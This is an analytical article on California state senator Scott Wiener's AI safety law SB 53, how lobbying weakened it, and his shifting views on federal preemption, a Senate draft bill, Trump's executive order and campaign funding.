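The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators had weakened the bill amid intense lobbying by AI companies. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics. Wiener had held talks with the trade group TechNet, and Anthropic had given technical help. When the outlet asked Wiener on September 17 about the amendments, he said he could not recall many details. His staff would not say who had asked for which change.

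Lobbying probably explains part of the result. In July, the Chamber of Commerce objected to the audits and asked for narrower definitions, and it got both changes. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI also said companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. But the Chamber did not get a grace period for correcting violations, or a rule based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The companies' influence is also hard to separate from Newsom's, because Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill.

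The cuts weakened Wiener's claim to be following the working group, which had recommended outside assessments and wanted whistleblower protection to cover contractors. Transformer observed that without audits, the law relied more on "trust" than on "verify", since catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend largely on an insider speaking up.

Wiener answered that the bill had struck a balance. At a second committee hearing, on September 11, he called it "very light touch" but also "impactful", according to CalMatters' transcript. He argued that safety rules serve innovation, because a disaster would provoke a much harsher reaction. He also said passing the bill would send "a very, very loud signal around the country".

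Wiener was less convincing on whistleblowers. In December, the San Francisco Public Press quoted him calling protection for people who report dangerous but legal practices "a very bold new step". The outlet replied that aviation, railroad and automotive workers already had such protection, and that it extended to contractors. But the outlet overstated SB 53's limits in a table saying that the law did not protect reports made before harm occurs. It acknowledged in the same article that covered employees may warn of a catastrophe in advance. Wiener believed that the law protected reports "before or after" harm, which critics said was true only of catastrophic risks. At a press event on November 10, he said he had no plans to update the law.

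## What federal law would Wiener accept?

Wiener wants a strong federal law on AI safety, and he has consistently opposed blocking state AI laws before Congress passes one. He has been less clear about what should happen to state laws afterward. In October 2025 he implied that an effective federal law could replace them. By November 2026 he was defending the states as places to try out rules, which fits better with a federal floor, meaning a national minimum that states can exceed.

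### Where opponents of preemption disagree

When Republicans tried to revive the moratorium in late 2025, Democrats opposed them from at least three positions:

- **No preemption.** The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, voted to oppose any language in that year's defense bill that would preempt state AI laws.
- **No preemption without a federal standard.** Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the House, did not object to preemption as such but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).
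- **A federal floor.** The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, wrote that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

Lieu and Bonta would disagree if Congress passed a good law and some state had a stricter one. Bonta would keep the stricter law, while Lieu's position would allow Congress to override it.

In 2025 Wiener sounded more like Lieu. He told a Sacramento audience in July that federal regulation would be "preferable", as Capitol Weekly recorded, and objected that the moratorium came without any. In the October interview that Frazier and colleagues published, he said Congress could "occupy the field", leaving states unable to add to federal rules or depart from them. He was describing Congress's legal power, not recommending that Congress use it. But he added that he worried about a "watered-down ineffective law" combined with preemption. This suggests he did not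 object to preemption by a strong law, since he would otherwise have had little reason to single out weak ones.

### The defense bill and the executive order

House Republicans next considered a last-minute addition, similar to the moratorium, to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025), and on November 18 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard". State attorneys general and more than 270 state lawmakers objected. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final text of the bill did not include preemption.

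Wiener called the campaign for preemption "a Night of the Living Dead" because it kept coming back. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025), he said Congress's power to preempt was "typically tied to enactment of a comprehensive regulatory scheme", and that people could then fight over its contents. This is again close to Lieu's view. Wiener also predicted that a ban with no federal replacement would be challenged in court. It probably would have been, though the precedents from trucking and internet taxes weaken his legal argument.

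Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11 titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking* (Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas, 2025) describes the order's three main parts. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, makes some federal funding conditional on states not enforcing such laws, and tells presidential advisers to propose a national framework to Congress. A new AI Litigation Task Force is responsible for the lawsuits. The funding at risk includes broadband grants, as it did in the Senate's version of the moratorium.

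KQED's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025) lists exemptions for child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. These exemptions limit what the advisers may propose to Congress, but they don't restrict which laws the task force may challenge. KQED also notes that only Congress has the authority to override state laws. Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025) therefore overstates the order's effect by describing it as "blocking" state regulations. The order could make state laws expensive to defend, but SB 53 still took effect on January 1, 2026.

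A draft of the order had called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", so Wiener had reason to expect that it would be a target. He told The New Republic that it was "a fever dream" to think a president could nullify state law by executive order. After the signing he called the order "ridiculous" and said that if the administration tried to enforce it, "we will see them in court", according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Threaten Legal Fight Over AI Executive Order*, a reprint of a Sacramento Bee story.

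A February 2026 headline in Broadband Breakfast quotes Wiener as calling the order "outrageous", but in the quoted remark he was objecting to federal inaction combined with a ban on state action. His description left out the order's request for a legislative proposal. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz defended the order as giving companies room to innovate "while Congress finishes the job". But the order threatened states with lawsuits and lost funding before Congress had passed any framework, so Wiener's complaint about preemption without a federal standard still applied.

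The best evidence that Wiener opposes all preemption is a letter from 20 Democratic state legislators that he led that month. KFI AM 640's *California Lawmakers Urge Congress to Protect State AI Laws* (2025) reports that it asked California's members of Congress to oppose any federal bill overriding state AI regulations. The passages that GovTech quotes are milder. The signatories objected to "forcing state legislatures to stand idle" and offered to help write federal legislation, through "a partnership that respects state authority". They plainly wanted a federal law of some kind, and one that kept a role for the states. (The Sacramento Bee dates the letter to December 11, before Trump signed the order, and KFI AM 640 to December 15.)

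### SB 53 as a national standard

At the Washington conference on February 9, 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would be a "good national standard". He added that it was not "the end or the exclusive approach", Route Fifty reported. He may have meant that states should stay free to go further, or only that Congress should expect to update the law. The reason he gave, that AI is "constantly evolving", supports the second reading.

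Another remark from the same event suggests that Wiener would want a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. He predicted that third-party audits, which were dropped from SB 53 in the legislature, could return under California's next governor. If Congress made SB 53 the maximum as well as the minimum, California could not add them. But he may have been assuming, as he usually did, that Congress would not act.

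By May, when his congressional campaign released its technology platform, Wiener was asking for much more than SB 53. The platform's online version, *Tech Policy*, proposes a civilian federal body to oversee AI safety. The largest developers would publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as SB 53 requires. They would also publish complete "model specs", which explain how a company has trained a model to behave. Developers could redact trade secrets from the public version but not from the regulator's copy.

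The platform also says "transparency is not enough". It calls for minimum safety standards, which SB 53 does not set, and for independent third parties to verify that companies meet them. Companies that fell short would face steep fines, and if one repeatedly and willfully violated the standards, a court could halt its development work until it complied. Mission Local (2026) noted that most AI companies say they test their models but have been reluctant to accept independent verification. Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals for the seat, proposed a stricter system in which companies would have to agree to a federal agency's safety standards and get a license from it before they could train models. Wiener would let them train without permission and rely on penalties.

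The platform is less specific about preemption. Under the heading "Block Big Tech's preemption gambit", Wiener attacks the ten-year moratorium for stripping "every level of government" of the power to act. This is an exaggeration, because Congress and federal agencies would have kept their powers. He promises to "defend states' right to govern when Washington won't", but does not say what he would do if Washington did govern, as he asks it to in the rest of the platform. He uses the phrase "national floor" only about protecting children online.

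### From the platform to Congress

By September 2026, laws in other states had given Wiener a practical reason to prefer a federal floor. New York had passed a law building on SB 53, and Illinois had passed the first state law requiring third-party safety auditors, according to a release from Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. If Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted standard in February, Illinois could not have enforced its audit requirement. In the same release, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies for a pact to slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. They stressed that the pact would not replace state, federal or international action.

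Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026) summarizes an interview Wiener gave MIT Technology Review soon after he won the election in November. He wanted a strong federal regulator and pointed to legislation from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who in 2024 had signed a letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. He also supported whistleblower protections, requirements for testing and auditing, and a "kill switch" to shut models down. He opposed broad federal preemption, arguing that states serve as laboratories.

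This argument differs from the one he stressed in 2025, when he defended state action mainly as a substitute for a Congress that would not act. A federal law would remove the need for a substitute, but states could still usefully try rules that Congress had not adopted. This is the clearest sign that Wiener has moved toward a federal floor, though it is not conclusive, because he could oppose "broad" preemption and still accept a narrow kind.

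His view of what the federal law should contain has changed much more. *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on December 3 he asked the new Congress to act within its first 100 days. He wanted it to block recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, until strong guardrails exist, "if ever" in Lotz's paraphrase. He also wanted a cap on the computing power used for AI research, development and training, and "a real regulator". Ten months earlier, he was recommending a transparency law. Lotz reports no comment from him on preemption.

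### Would he accept the Senate draft?

A bill under negotiation in the Senate could force Wiener to choose between a strong federal law and the states' freedom to go further. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarizes a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium in the Senate; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would cover only the most advanced models. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but it was unclear which ones because the negotiators had not published a text as of mid-September.

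The draft is tougher than Wiener's platform in one respect. It would let the government block a dangerous model before its release, while the platform would have a court stop a company only after repeated, willful violations. But that power might not cover models that a company uses only internally, and recursive self-improvement can happen without any release. On that point the draft, as Stan describes it, falls short of what Wiener was asking for by December.

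The draft might pass the test Wiener suggested in October 2025, because a law that lets the federal government block a model is hardly "watered-down". However, the negotiators had yet to settle how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The draft would be harder to accept under his November 2026 argument, since an override that covered Illinois's audit law would end the kind of experiment he wants states to conduct.

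The answer depends largely on what Wiener means by broad preemption. A law that displaced only state rules on frontier models would leave most state AI laws alone but would displace SB 53. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which would preempt state laws on model development for three years, raised the same difficulty. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Wiener could reject such a draft as too weak without deciding whether he would accept preemption by a stronger law.

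Wiener may not be able to avoid the decision for long, because Trump has called for a single federal standard and any strong bill Trump would sign is likely to preempt at least some state laws. Wiener told MIT Technology Review that he was worried about getting legislation past Trump, who has called concern about catastrophic AI risk a "hoax". Wiener's influence is also uncertain. He hopes to join a select committee on AI if Democrats create one, but *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) points out that he will be a freshman.

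### Should California set national rules?

Other critics besides Rozenshtein objected to one state making AI policy for the whole country. A House subcommittee held a September 2025 hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" In his written testimony, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said Congress needed to set a clear national framework promptly (Thierer 2025).

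Wiener had answered a version of this objection in a February 2024 interview with Semafor. He denied that California was becoming the de facto federal regulator and described its laws as "California protecting California residents". But he was also counting on the national influence that his critics complain about. He said that the state's size and its role in technology meant "we definitely set a standard for other states", and that he hoped the federal government would eventually follow.

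He gave a better reply in October 2025, when he said it would be arrogant to expect other states to "cut and paste" California's laws and suggested that states work together on consistent rules. New York and Illinois have since written their own versions, and their legislators answer to their own voters. The objection would also be much weaker if Congress adopted SB 53's rules, because members from every state would have voted on them. But it would return under a federal floor, because California could exceed the national minimum and companies might again apply the stricter rule across the country. A strong federal law with preemption would address the objection more fully than the floor Wiener now seems to favor.

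### The campaign money

Wiener's campaign benefited from more than $3 million from Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and gets substantial funding from Anthropic. Chakrabarti argued during the race that AI money was a reward. New India Abroad reported that he accused Wiener of meeting with industry lobbyists and then watering down his AI legislation until it was "practically meaningless".

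Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first American legislator to get AI regulation passed, according to Newsroom America. That claim is too broad, since states had passed more than a hundred AI laws before SB 53, but it is fair if he meant safety rules for frontier models. A group that favors regulation could plausibly back him for that reason, though its money could still influence him in Congress.

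Chakrabarti was right that SB 53 became weaker and that companies had lobbied for some of the changes. But calling it "practically meaningless" is unfair, because it makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Wiener's later proposals are also hard to explain as favors to Anthropic. Independent verification and court orders to stop development would apply to Anthropic as well as its competitors, and a cap on computing power for research and training would restrict its main business. His support for federal regulation is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic has also said it prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state laws.
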